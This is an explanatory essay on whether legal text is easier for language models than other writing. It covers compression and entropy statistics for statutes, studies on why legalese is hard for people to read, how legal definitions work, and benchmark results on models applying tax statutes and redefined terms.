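# Is Legal Language Easier for AI Than Other Text? The Limits of Treating Statutes as Code

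## The claim that law suits language models, and what legal text is made of

Legal language is the language of statutes, regulations, contracts and court opinions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on very large collections of writing and generate text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Lawyers now use them to search case law, summarise documents and draft contracts and briefs.

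Many people who build or study language models think law suits them unusually well, and they give three different reasons. The vocabulary version of the claim is that legal terms have precise definitions. The regularity version is that lawyers have written nearly everything down for centuries and reuse the same wording. The code version is that a statute already works much like a computer program, with facts as input and a legal result as output. The same person often holds all three, but one can be true without the others. Repetitive text can lack precise terms, for instance, and precisely defined terms can appear in text that doesn't work like a program.

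### The kinds of legal text

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and regulations are the more detailed rules that government agencies make under it. A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce between the people who made it. A court opinion is a judge's written explanation of a decision. In countries such as the United States and Britain, lower courts must follow the opinions of higher ones, so an opinion about one dispute becomes law for later disputes.

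Statutes, regulations, court decisions and contracts cannot safely be read alone. The US Fair Labor Standards Act gives most employees overtime pay but exempts anyone working in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". Congress left the Secretary of Labor to define those words, and the resulting regulations set out salary tests and descriptions of duties. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that an oil-rig supervisor who earned more than $200,000 a year, at a daily rate, was not an exempt executive because his pay did not count as a salary under the regulations. His employer could not have avoided paying overtime by contract either, since courts do not enforce an employee's promise to give it up. Someone reading only the statute would have had little chance of predicting any of this.

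A statute's meaning can change even when its text does not. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, point to the phrase "good character" in the British Nationality Act. Different officials can apply it differently, and court decisions can shift its meaning over time, so how it applies may depend on who is deciding and in what year.

Lawyers also write many letters, memos, motions (requests to a judge) and briefs (written arguments), which have no legal force of their own. Enthusiasts for legal AI tend to draw their examples from these working documents, but a finding about routine letters does not necessarily apply to statutes.

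### How a language model continues text

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes next-word prediction as two steps. The model converts the text so far into a sequence of numbers, then runs those numbers through a mathematical function that gives every word in its dictionary a probability of coming next. Given "have a nice", an older OpenAI model, babbage-02, assigned 47.7% to "day", 9.8% to "weekend" and 0.000023% to "thusly". A separate rule then picks a word, usually at random but weighted by the probabilities. The program adds that word to the end of the text and starts again.

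The model learns these probabilities during training. Software shows it text with words missing and adjusts its internal settings until the missing words get high probability. After billions of examples, the model reproduces grammar, then style, then larger patterns such as the usual order of passages. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings and tasks that software can mark automatically, which is why a chatbot answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

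Language models can write very good routine legal documents. In *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, law professor Frank Fagan (2024) uses the example of a removal letter, which explains to a client why a dispute should move to a federal court. A model asked for one, he writes, returns "the average removal letter", a text that looks a bit like all the removal letters in its training data. Fagan admits that this is a simplification, but he thinks averaging is a virtue for routine work because the average of a thousand documents is unlikely to share the faults of the worst one.

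The same mechanism also produces text that is plausible and false. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. An American case citation has a rigid form (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series title, a page), so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The regularity of legal writing made the error in the brief harder to see.

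### Who holds each version

These versions of the claim are often made together. Maxwell (2025), in *Harvey*, a profile of the legal AI company for an investment research service, describes legal services as built around "language, logic, rules" and therefore a "perfect fit for AI". In the American Arbitration Association's podcast interview *Harvey’s Gabe Pereyra on the Future of Legal AI*, Harvey's co-founder and president calls law a "perfect application" of language models and can think of only one better, coding. Harvey sells AI software to law firms, so Pereyra has a commercial interest in this view. Maxwell counts $806 million in funding for the company by July 2025, and the podcast's hosts mention a valuation of $8 billion.

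Pereyra's assessment is also more qualified than the slogan. Pereyra does not expect anyone to trust AI to handle a complex acquisition or antitrust case end to end, even in the next decade. In Masters of Scale's *How Harvey is reinventing legal work with AI*, Pereyra adds that the most valuable legal data is in partners' heads and firms' emails. Models can train on final filings, which are often public, but their training data rarely includes the lawyer's reasons for drafting a document one way and not another.

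The best-known advocate of the vocabulary version is Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent who has trained models on legal text for years. In *Teaching Machines the ‘Language of Law’*, an article for the legal services vendor Elevate, Katz (2020) wrote that lawyers learn to use words so precisely that people treat legalese as its own language. But he concluded that this made law harder for the software of the day, which had learned from everyday English and handled Latin phrases and terms of art poorly. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Can LLMs Read Privacy Policies Like Lawyers?*, likewise list law's "unique vocabulary" as one reason legal text is difficult to classify without legal training.

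Katz's answer was to train models on legal text. With colleagues, Katz built LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks, and compared seven models on it. The model trained on legal text did best on average, and Katz concluded in Illinois Tech's *New Research Shows That AI Models Taught Legalese Are Surprisingly Efficient* (2022) that a legally trained system "is just going to perform better". The university's article extends the finding to "any type of task", which a benchmark of legal tasks can't support. It is also unclear whether legally trained models keep their advantage over much larger general models. Alexander Kardos-Nyheim, who founded the company Safe Sign to build a law-specialised model and later joined Thomson Reuters, says in Hogan Lovells' *HL Influencers* that the long-run superiority of such models "remains a hypothesis". Maxwell cites a discouraging precedent from finance, where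 some general models matched or beat BloombergGPT, a model built for that field.

Fagan makes the regularity version of the claim, writing that legal writing is "routine and programmatic, but with a creative purpose". Damien Riehl makes it too, in an interview in Seyfarth's *Best of Pioneers and Pathfinders* that he gave while at the legal research company vLex. He cites "a billion legal documents worldwide" in vLex's collection and, asked in effect how varied legal phrasing is, says there are maybe two ways to say "motion to dismiss" (a request to throw a case out early, which Californians call a demurrer). Riehl's employer had a commercial interest in the claim, since it sold access to that collection, but the quantity of text is not in doubt. Bucerius Law School's *KL3M Dataset Paper Release* describes a training collection, which Katz helped to assemble, of over 132 million documents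 and 1.3 trillion tokens, the words and word-fragments that a model processes. Scholars with no product to sell can be enthusiastic too. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) calls law "a very suitable application domain" for language models, citing uses such as summarising, translating and searching.

The main proponent of the code version is James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. In *Programming Languages and Law*, Grimmelmann (2022) sees a "nearly exact analogy" between what programmers write and what lawmakers write. Programmers use the right words to make a computer do something, and lawyers use the right words to change people's rights and obligations. Grimmelmann does not apply this equally to all law. The fields best suited to formal treatment use rules rather than standards (a speed limit of 30 rather than a duty to drive carefully), their participants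 prize clarity, and their documents recombine standard parts. Grimmelmann's examples are contracts, wills, intellectual property licences and parts of property law.

Grimmelmann is also one of the main doubters of AI judges. With Sobel and Stein, he argues that language models are not yet fit to interpret law in court. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) and Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, object to treating models as authorities on what ordinary words mean. Grimmelmann's doubts are compatible with his view of how legal texts are put together, because they concern whether predicting words is a sound way to find out what a text means.

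### Three meanings of "amenable"

People who call law "amenable" to language models, "suitable" for them, or a "perfect fit" can mean that legal text is easy to predict, that models answer legal questions correctly, or that people can check the answers. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these three meanings.

A text is easy to predict when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. Researchers can measure this without knowing any law, and the regularity version of the claim most directly concerns this kind of predictability. But predictable wording need not have a settled meaning. *Lawyers, Humility, and LLMs* (lu.is, 2026) describes a sentence in bond contracts that has passed from deal to deal with only slight changes since the late 1800s. By the late 1990s, leading practitioners were suggesting that nobody knew what it meant. In 2000 a court gave it a meaning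 that most specialists thought was wrong, and the lawyers who wrote these contracts complained but kept using it. Litigation worth billions of dollars followed before law firms began to fix the wording in 2016. Lawyers could reproduce the sentence without knowing what it meant, and a language model could do the same.

A model can give the right answer only if there is one. Janeček and Sartor note that, on a narrow understanding, interpretation begins only where there is doubt, and otherwise people simply apply the text. Their example is the much-discussed rule "No vehicles in the park". A lorry is a clear case because competent lawyers agree on how the rule applies to it, while a small child's bicycle is a hard case because they may disagree. The vocabulary version of the claim should hold best for clear cases, provided that the definitions do settle them and that models follow the definitions.

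Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often models answer correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so different models face the same test. LegalBench, which Chau and Livermore describe, has 162 tasks covering six kinds of legal reasoning, such as spotting the issue in a story or recalling a rule. For classification tasks, its creators required the model's output to match an expected answer exactly. For tasks that ask the model to apply a rule, people marked the answers by hand with a grading guide. With either method, someone has to decide in advance what a good answer looks like, which tends to favour questions on which lawyers agree.

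Some tests that seem to measure correctness measure something looser. Harvey's founders began by having a model answer 100 landlord-tenant questions from an online forum. They showed the answers to three attorneys without mentioning AI, and asked whether they would feel comfortable sending each one to a client unedited. Maxwell reports that the attorneys approved 86 (Pereyra remembers 80 to 85%), which was a striking result in 2022. However, an answer can pass that test by sounding right, even if it is wrong.

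Thomas Gorissen, whose company Legalese sells a language for "rules as code" (publishing or administering legal rules as executable programs), thinks models improved so fast at programming because their work can be checked automatically. A computer can run a program written by a model and immediately report whether it works, and developers can repeat this at enormous scale. Law lacks such a check, or as Gorissen (2026) puts it in *From Vibes to Verification*, "Code Has Compilers. Law Has Opinions". If he is right, the success of models at coding is weak evidence that they will do equally well on law, however similar the two kinds of text look.

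Gorissen slightly overstates the contrast between checking code and checking legal answers. A compiler only confirms that a program is well formed, and tests only cover the cases that someone thought to include. Some legal answers are also quick to check. Riehl describes a vLex product that fetches real cases first, has the model write from them and prints the relevant paragraph beside each answer, so a lawyer can confirm in seconds that the case exists and contains the passage. Judging whether the passage supports the argument takes longer. Large firms rely on several layers of more senior lawyers to do this when they review associates' work, and Pereyra credits these layers with making firms willing to adopt Harvey before its citations were reliable.

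Legalese aims to supply the missing loop by rewriting legal rules in its own language, L4. A computer can then apply a rule to a set of facts, return yes or no, and list which conditions the facts met. Anyone can easily confirm that the program applied the L4 rule correctly, but someone who knows the law still has to confirm that the L4 rule means the same as the statute.

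## How predictable legal text is, and why people find it hard to read

Compression software saves space by storing repeated passages only once, so the amount a legal text shrinks indicates how repetitive it is. Word entropy measures how evenly a text uses its different words. Statutes look unusual in how much they compress but fairly ordinary in their word entropy.

### Two measures of repetition

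The compression factor is a text's original size divided by its size after lossless compression, the kind that allows a perfect reconstruction of the original:

compression factor = original size ÷ compressed size

The common program gzip compresses text by replacing each string of characters that occurred a little earlier with a short pointer to the earlier copy. It then gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes. Text full of stock phrases therefore shrinks far more than a random string, which hardly shrinks at all.

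Word entropy starts from a count of how often each word occurs. If word *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the Shannon entropy, named after the founder of information theory, is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is high when many words share the text evenly and low when a few words dominate. Longer texts contain more different words, which pushes H up, so researchers divide it by the highest value it could take. For a text with V different words, that is log₂ V:

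normalised entropy = H ÷ log₂ V

The score lies between 0 and 1. A ten-word text that uses two words five times each scores 1. If one word appears nine times and the other once, the score drops to about 0.47.

Long legal texts and two kinds of comparison text have these averages:

| Texts | Compression factor | Size after compression | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian acts (English) | 5.00 | 20% | 0.73 |
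| UK acts | 4.68 | 21% | 0.74 |
| US federal regulations (2019) | 4.16 | 24% | 0.78 |
| US Code | 4.11 | 24% | 0.74 |
| European Parliament speeches (English) | 3.02 | 33% | 0.77 |
| Shakespeare | 2.52 | 40% | 0.80 |

Gzip compresses the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, to about a quarter of its size, but Shakespeare only to two-fifths. German acts and French codes compress almost exactly as much as the US Code, by factors of 4.12 and 4.10, so the repetition that gzip exploits isn't specific to drafting in English.

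Normalised entropy varies little between the texts and doesn't separate law from other writing. US regulations, for example, score slightly higher than parliamentary speeches. The measure uses only word counts, so shuffling a statute's words would not change it. Together, the two columns suggest that statutes use their vocabulary about as evenly as other texts do, but keep repeating the same phrases.

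Zipf's law also gives a mathematical reason to expect similar entropy scores across different kinds of text. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2025), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, studied six collections of books, web pages and tweets, each with over a billion words. Word frequencies in such collections roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. For a large vocabulary of V distinct words, this gives an entropy, in natural logarithms, of about ½ ln V + ln ln V. Dividing by ln V to normalise it yields roughly 0.78 for a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 0.74 for one of 10,000. Most of the scores in the table fall in that narrow range, so normalised entropy is of little use for identifying what is special about legal text.

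The compression result is more informative but also limited. Gzip only finds exact repeats within about the previous 32,000 characters, so it misses a phrase that recurs a hundred pages later or with one word changed. The averages also use just the first 150,000 characters of each text and leave out anything shorter. That removes about seven in eight of the UK acts, so the British figure describes the openings of unusually long statutes. The comparison texts are speeches and Shakespeare, and instruction manuals or software might well compress as much as statutes do.

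Text length also complicates other evidence that legal text is regular. Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, reconstructed the Code from 1926 to 2023 and found that its normalised entropy had fallen, which they read as a sign of standardisation. But the Code also grew enormously, and under the formula above a larger vocabulary lowers the score by itself. By another measure the Code resembles ordinary prose, because new words appear as it grows at a rate close to that of newspapers and web pages.

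### Why people struggle with the same text

People find legal documents hard to read, even though repetition ought to help them. Eric Martínez, a lawyer who became a cognitive scientist, has spent several years studying why with Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson. In *What did I sign?*, an early experiment, people remembered and understood less of a contract in legal wording than of a plain-English translation. Those with more language experience understood more but didn't remember more.

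Martínez, Mollica and Gibson then looked for the features that make legal language hard to read, in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022). According to the abstract, reprinted on the blog beSpacific, they compared contracts with nine other genres of written and spoken English, using about 10 million words. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, non-standard capitals and center-embedded clauses. A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause, so the reader has to remember the first half of the sentence until the second half arrives.

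*Objection No One Can Understand What You're Saying*, from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, gives the example of a contract that cuts severance pay if a payment by the company would incur a special tax. The drafter put a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" between "any payment or benefit by the Company" and "would be subject to excise tax". Moving the definition into its own sentence makes the rule easy to follow.

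In two experiments with 184 people, readers, including experienced ones, recalled and understood less of the excerpts that had these features. Embedded clauses hurt recall the most. Replacing rare words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" helped, while passive verbs and odd capitals made no difference to understanding. The researchers concluded that the difficulty comes largely from the limits of working memory, and they rejected the usual defence of legalese, that law needs difficult language for its technical concepts.

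That conclusion is convincing for the excerpts tested, but it may not hold for all law. A legal-writing blog post, UT Austin's *Readable Contracts, part 2*, notes that the contracts were commercial ones between parties with lawyers, and its author found no apartment leases or car insurance among them. The author also warns that some legal terms are risky to replace, though perhaps not many, since courts had interpreted only 3% of the words in one standard contract for buying property.

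The group's next study tested 105 lawyers. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that they recalled about 45% of a legal document and just over 50% of a plain-English version. Non-lawyers typically recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain version, so lawyers remembered roughly as much from legalese as non-lawyers did from plain English.

Style clearly matters, but plain wording raised recall by only about 5 to 12 percentage points. These tests also measured whether people could take in a short excerpt, which is easier than working out how it applies to a dispute. Specialised concepts may matter much more when people have to apply the text.

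More than 100 other lawyers rated the plain versions as better written and equally enforceable, which made it unlikely that lawyers write legalese because they prefer it or think it necessary. The researchers guessed instead that lawyers copy old contracts and squeeze new conditions into the existing sentences.

Their next experiments counted against that guess. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 people, recruited online, to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and stories about people committing them. In the laws, 48.1% of sentences had an embedded clause, against 5.8% in the stories. In half of the tasks, people received some details only after finishing a first draft, but having to edit made no significant difference.

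Stories are a weak comparison, because they don't need to state conditions and penalties. A second experiment therefore asked 80 people to write either a law or a tour guide's description of the same law for foreign visitors. The gap narrowed but remained large, at 54.6% for laws against 25.7% for descriptions. The researchers' "magic spell" hypothesis is that laws use a distinctive structure to signal that their words have power, just as spells use rhyme.

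Ken Adams, who sells contract-drafting training and templates, rejects this explanation in Adams on Contract Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. He argues that laws are more constrained than stories or descriptions, and that participants may have copied the bloated style they had seen all their lives. The second point is hard to separate from the researchers' own view. In MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, Gibson describes "an implicit rule that this is how laws should sound", and people could follow such a rule with or without any sense of ritual.

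On either explanation, people with no legal training produced the structure on request. If amateurs can imitate a style from memory, a language model can too, and neither needs to know any law to do it. Embedded clauses may also be easier for a model than for a person. People have to remember the unfinished clause, whereas a model has every earlier word of the sentence available each time it computes the next one.

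### Training on legal text

If legal wording is so distinctive, extra training on it should help a model. Results on LexGLUE, a 2022 benchmark, support this for an older generation of systems, since a model trained on legal text did best. Most of the benchmark's seven tasks involve classifying text, such as assigning a contract clause to a topic or flagging potentially unfair clauses in a website's terms of service. The models tested were small by current standards, and they labelled text instead of writing it.

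*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes the best-documented recent collection of legal text. About 72% of its tokens come from company filings with the US securities regulator. Court opinions in its main case-law source supply a little over 1%, and the entire US Code supplies 70 million tokens, or about one in every 19,000. Claims about the sheer quantity of legal text can therefore mislead, because most of this text is paperwork that the law requires rather than the law itself.

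Specialisation does bring one measurable gain. The team tuned its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to legal and financial documents. It stores this material 30 to 40% more efficiently than the tokenizer for OpenAI's older GPT-2, which is another sign of how regular the wording is. The team also trained small language models on the data, but they report no comparison with general models. A fair test would compare a legally trained model with a general one of similar size and date on the same legal tasks. General models can also learn from much of the same material, since US statutes and court opinions carry no copyright.

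### Predicting a clause and understanding it

A commercial lease might say, "The tenant may not assign this lease without the landlord's written consent, unless the new tenant is a company in the same group." A model trained on thousands of leases will easily predict nearly all of these 23 words. Changing "unless" to "even if" leaves the sentence just as smooth to read, and gzip compresses it about as well. But a tenant that assigns the lease to a sister company without written consent, which the original wording allowed, now breaks the lease.

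Next-word training averages a model's error over all the words, with no extra weight for the word that decides the meaning. A poor guess at "unless" therefore has little effect on the average if the model predicts the other words well. Changing "may not" to "may" would also barely affect the average, though it would do as much damage to the meaning.

A model drafting a lease can't learn from past leases which version of a clause to use, because that depends on what the landlord and tenant agreed, so someone has to tell it. When the model reads a finished lease, the wording is already on the page, but the model may answer from the usual form of the clause instead. This risk should be greatest where the parties departed from the standard wording, which is often where they bargained hardest. Even a model that applies "unless" correctly needs to know which companies count as "the same group",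 and the lease may define that phrase many pages earlier.

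## How legal definitions work, and whether models follow them

A statute or contract can give a word a meaning that replaces or extends its everyday one. Lawyers call such a word a defined term. Contracts usually mark defined terms with capital letters, but most statutes don't, so someone may read an ordinary word in section 40 without noticing that section 3 changed its meaning.

### What a definition contains

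The verb in a legal definition usually shows whether the definition is complete. If a housing law provides that "pet" means a cat or a dog, a rabbit is not a pet under that law. If the law provides instead that "pet" includes a cat or a dog, a rabbit probably is one, because the ordinary sense of the word still applies and the list only adds to it or removes doubt. Courts sometimes treat a list after "includes" as complete when the rest of the law supports that reading.

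An "includes" definition can extend a word well beyond its ordinary meaning. Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, "employ" includes "to suffer or permit to work", so a business that knowingly lets people work can employ them without hiring them.

A definition also has a scope, the part of the law to which it applies. Section 152 of the US tax code defines "dependent" (roughly, a person whom a taxpayer supports) "for purposes of this subtitle", which covers income tax. Other definitions apply to a single section, or to a whole act unless the context requires otherwise. Two acts can define the same word differently. A farm worker is generally an employee under the Fair Labor Standards Act, but the National Labor Relations Act, which protects the right to form a union, excludes agricultural labourers from its definition of "employee".

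Many definitions depend on other definitions. Section 152 defines a dependent as either a "qualifying child" or a "qualifying relative", and defines both phrases further down. A taxpayer's younger sister can be a qualifying child. A friend who lives in the taxpayer's home all year can be a qualifying relative without being related to anyone there.

Cross-references can make a definition depend on other sections. A qualifying relative must earn less than the "exemption amount", which section 151 sets. In 2017 Congress cut that amount to zero for several years. Read literally, the change meant that nobody could be a qualifying relative, since income can't be less than zero for this test. The tax authority announced in 2018 that it would use $4,150 for this purpose instead.

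A definition can also contradict everyday meaning. California's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" as "a wild fish, mollusk, crustacean, invertebrate, amphibian" or a part or egg of one. The state's endangered species law protects native birds, mammals, fish, amphibians, reptiles and plants, but does not mention insects. When the state moved to protect four species of bumble bee, almond growers and other farm groups sued. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), an appeal court ruled that the bees could qualify as fish because they are invertebrates.

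Judges disagreed about that definition even though it was explicit. The trial judge sided with the growers and read "invertebrate" as covering only sea creatures. The growers also had a reasonable argument from the text, because the endangered species law lists amphibians separately, which would be pointless if "fish" already covered them. The appeal court relied partly on the fact that the state had protected a land snail under the same wording decades earlier.

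### A worked example

An invented housing law shows how these parts fit together:

- Section 1: A tenant with a monthly income under 2,000 is entitled to a payment of 300.
- Section 2: "Tenant" includes a lodger. "Income" excludes student loans.
- Section 3: Section 1 does not apply to a person living with a close relative, unless the relative is over 70.

Ana is a lodger. She earns 1,900 a month, receives a student loan of 400 a month and lives with her uncle, who is 72. To decide her claim, an official has to take four steps:

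1. Someone who rents a room in another person's home is often not a tenant in the ordinary sense. Section 2 extends the word to lodgers, so section 1 can apply to Ana.
2. Ana receives 2,300 a month in total. Section 2 takes out the loan, which leaves 1,900, and that is under the limit.
3. Ana lives with her uncle. If an uncle is a close relative, section 3 blocks the payment.
4. The uncle is over 70, so the block does not apply, and Ana gets 300.

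An official who takes "income" in the loose everyday sense, as all the money that comes in each month, stops at 2,300 and turns Ana down. Other mistakes lead to the same refusal, and one mistake leads to the right answer:

| How the official reads the law | Payment |
|---|---|
| Applies every section correctly | 300 |
| Uses the everyday sense of "tenant" | 0 |
| Uses the everyday sense of "income" | 0 |
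| Applies section 3 but overlooks "unless" (and counts the uncle as a close relative) | 0 |
| Overlooks section 3 altogether | 300 |

A test that marks only the final answer would therefore pass an official or a model that never read section 3. It also couldn't show which of the three other mistakes led to a refusal. Researchers have had to design tests that check each step separately.

### Tests on tax law and invented statutes

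The best-known test of applying a statute to facts is SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme released in 2020. It consists of nine sections of the US tax code, including section 152, and 376 short cases about taxpayers. In 276 cases, the model must decide whether a statement about the taxpayers follows from the statute or contradicts it. In the other 100, it must calculate how much tax someone owes.

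SARA tests clear cases, so it leaves out some of the difficulty of real law. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), SARA's creators edited the nine sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous. *LegalBench* (2023), which incorporates SARA, describes the yes-or-no format as an approximation, because real statutory questions usually don't have a strictly binary answer.

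Early machine-learning systems did badly on these cases, although a program that experts wrote by hand solved every one. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) attributes the systems' poor results to the small amount of training data. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on 100 of the yes-or-no cases. GPT-3 scored 71% with its best prompt, compared with 59% for the best earlier system and 50% for always giving the same answer. With the same prompt but no statute, it scored 38%.

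Some of GPT-3's mistakes came from applying the wrong paragraph. One case asked whether Alice, who had married Bob's father, was related to Bob under a paragraph that covers fathers, mothers and ancestors. GPT-3 correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but still answered yes, although stepparents have their own paragraph just below. The researchers attributed this to confusion between the two paragraphs. Everyday meaning may also have contributed, since many people would call a stepmother a kind of mother.

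GPT-3 had probably seen the tax code in training, and it remembered parts of it incorrectly. To rule out memory, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote software that generates statutes with invented terms. In one statute, subsection (a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as an oxideney or a chastiles, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as a portle or a frestes. GPT-3 was asked whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It doesn't, because portles fall under subsection (c). GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost word for word and then answered that subsection (b) applied.

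GPT-3 was right 78% of the time on statutes of this size, the simplest in the test. Accuracy fell to between 66% and 70% when each term had three or four alternatives instead of two. In the runs with invented words, 2,204 of 2,272 errors came from applying a provision that didn't apply. Rewriting the statutes as plain numbered sentences made almost no difference, so the legal numbering was not the main obstacle. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 100% on the simplest statutes and 81% on the most complex ones tested.

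Invented words make it possible to test whether a model can follow a chain of definitions, but they remove another difficulty of real statutes, which is setting aside a word's everyday meaning. "Portle" has no everyday meaning, while a model reading Ana's statute has already seen the word "income" many times.

### Finding the definition

A reader must find a definition before following it. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested models on this with tasks that any paralegal should get right, such as quoting the text at a given citation, giving the citation for a quoted line, or saying where a law defines a term. The tests used witness transcripts, statutes written in invented words, and the real US Code.

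Document length was the main problem. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 94% when the documents fitted into 4,000 tokens, but 50% when they filled 128,000, about the length of a novel. It did better at finding where the US Code defines a term, scoring 97% on the short documents and 88% on the long ones.

One of the tasks tested whether a model would use the legal text it was given or a version it had memorized. The researchers took a real section of the US Code and made a small change that affected its meaning, such as adding one to a number or turning "shall" into "may". They then asked for the exact text. In 1,000 trials, GPT-4-turbo gave the old wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 did so 17 times and GPT-4o 10 times. Even these low rates matter, because a lawyer who pastes in a newly amended statute would have no reason to expect an answer based on the old one.

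Training on 9,900 examples reduced these weaknesses in the older GPT-3.5, which then scored between 98% and 100% on every short-document task. But its accuracy on SARA's yes-or-no cases rose only from 54% to 61%, so looking up text reliably was a small part of applying it.

### Newer models on the same skill

Models have improved greatly on SARA since then. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave newer models all the statutes and asked them the questions directly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 95% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-5.1 gave the exact tax owed in 82% of the numerical cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4o.

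Some of this improvement may come from memorization, because SARA has been public since 2020. To check, Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed each model the original text of a SARA case among near-copies with a few words swapped, and asked it to pick the original. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. Gemini had almost certainly seen the test before.

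Scores barely changed when the researchers paraphrased cases that needed no arithmetic. But GPT-5's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions involving numbers fell from 98% to 73% when they changed the numbers in both the statutes and the cases.

Memory doesn't explain all of that fall. In the sets with changed cases, the researchers made the false statements wrong by only 1 to 5% of the correct tax, so a small arithmetic error was enough to produce a wrong answer. A steady yes-or-no score is also weak evidence of sound reasoning, since GPT-4o stayed at about 80% on every version even though the model rarely got the exact tax right.

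The tax amounts are a better guide. When both sets of numbers were changed, GPT-5 fell from 80% to 74%, GPT-5.1 from 82% to 66%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 54%. There were only about 100 cases, so GPT-5's drop could be chance, but the 16-point drops are harder to dismiss. Even so, these models were mostly applying the altered rules, and did far better than GPT-4o did on the original ones.

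Some SARA cases remained hard. In *DeonticBench* (2026), Dou, Brena and colleagues, including Holzenberger and Van Durme, tested eight general-purpose models, none newer than GPT-5.2, on 35 SARA tax-amount cases. The best result was 44%. The researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so the score doesn't represent performance on all of SARA.

### Overriding the everyday meaning

Other experiments test whether a model will set aside a word's usual meaning when given a new one. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used 1,244 questions that people had written for an earlier project. A question might redefine π as 462 and then ask for its first digit. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%, so not every current model reliably follows a stated definition.

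A word's familiar meaning may still influence a model that answers correctly. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts that redefine a word, for example by making "doctor" mean "forest", and measures how much probability the model still gives to a word associated with the old meaning, such as "hospital". In three of the four groups of words tested, models had more trouble with the new definition when their preference for the old association was stronger. Legal drafters mostly redefine common words, which tend to have strong associations.

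Models also seem to respond to how firmly a prompt states a definition. In a translation task in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), replacing "means" with "may mean" cut the use of the supplied meaning from 75% to 57%. This is encouraging for legal text, where the verb matters, but the task didn't test whether models apply the legal difference between "means" and "includes".

The bigger risk is that the model never sees the definition. Wu and Xiao describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks, so the distributor doesn't have to report the use of a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it saw only the reporting clause, which doesn't hint at the narrower meaning, and right when it also saw the definition.

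Wu and Xiao measured this effect with made-up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when they depended on a redefined common word, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Unlike a familiar word, an invented one may at least alert the model that a definition is missing. Asking again doesn't help much. When the researchers put each question to DeepSeek V4 Flash ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original errors identically in all ten answers.

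Many legal products show a model only the passages that a search retrieves. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with commercial contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. Giving the model the whole document avoids this problem, but the model must still be able to find the definition in a long text.

Supplying the definitions helped much more with made-up vocabularies than with real contracts. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97% on the made-up questions. On 1,500 contract questions, weighted towards difficult ones, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones.

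Some of the remaining errors come from the contracts, whose definitions refer to other clauses or to attachments. In one case, the answer depended on a redacted attachment. Other errors come from the test itself. A model wrote the questions and the answer key, and when one of the researchers checked 27 questions by hand, some doubtful and some ordinary, 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. The contract result is therefore only a rough indication, but the result for made-up vocabularies is fairly solid.

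### Exceptions to exceptions

Ana's claim also depends on the word "unless", which creates an exception to an exception. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with this structure, some real and some invented. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. These errors were all wrongful refusals, the same result Ana would get from an official who missed "unless". A prompt that warned the model about the problem reduced the wrongful refusals to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

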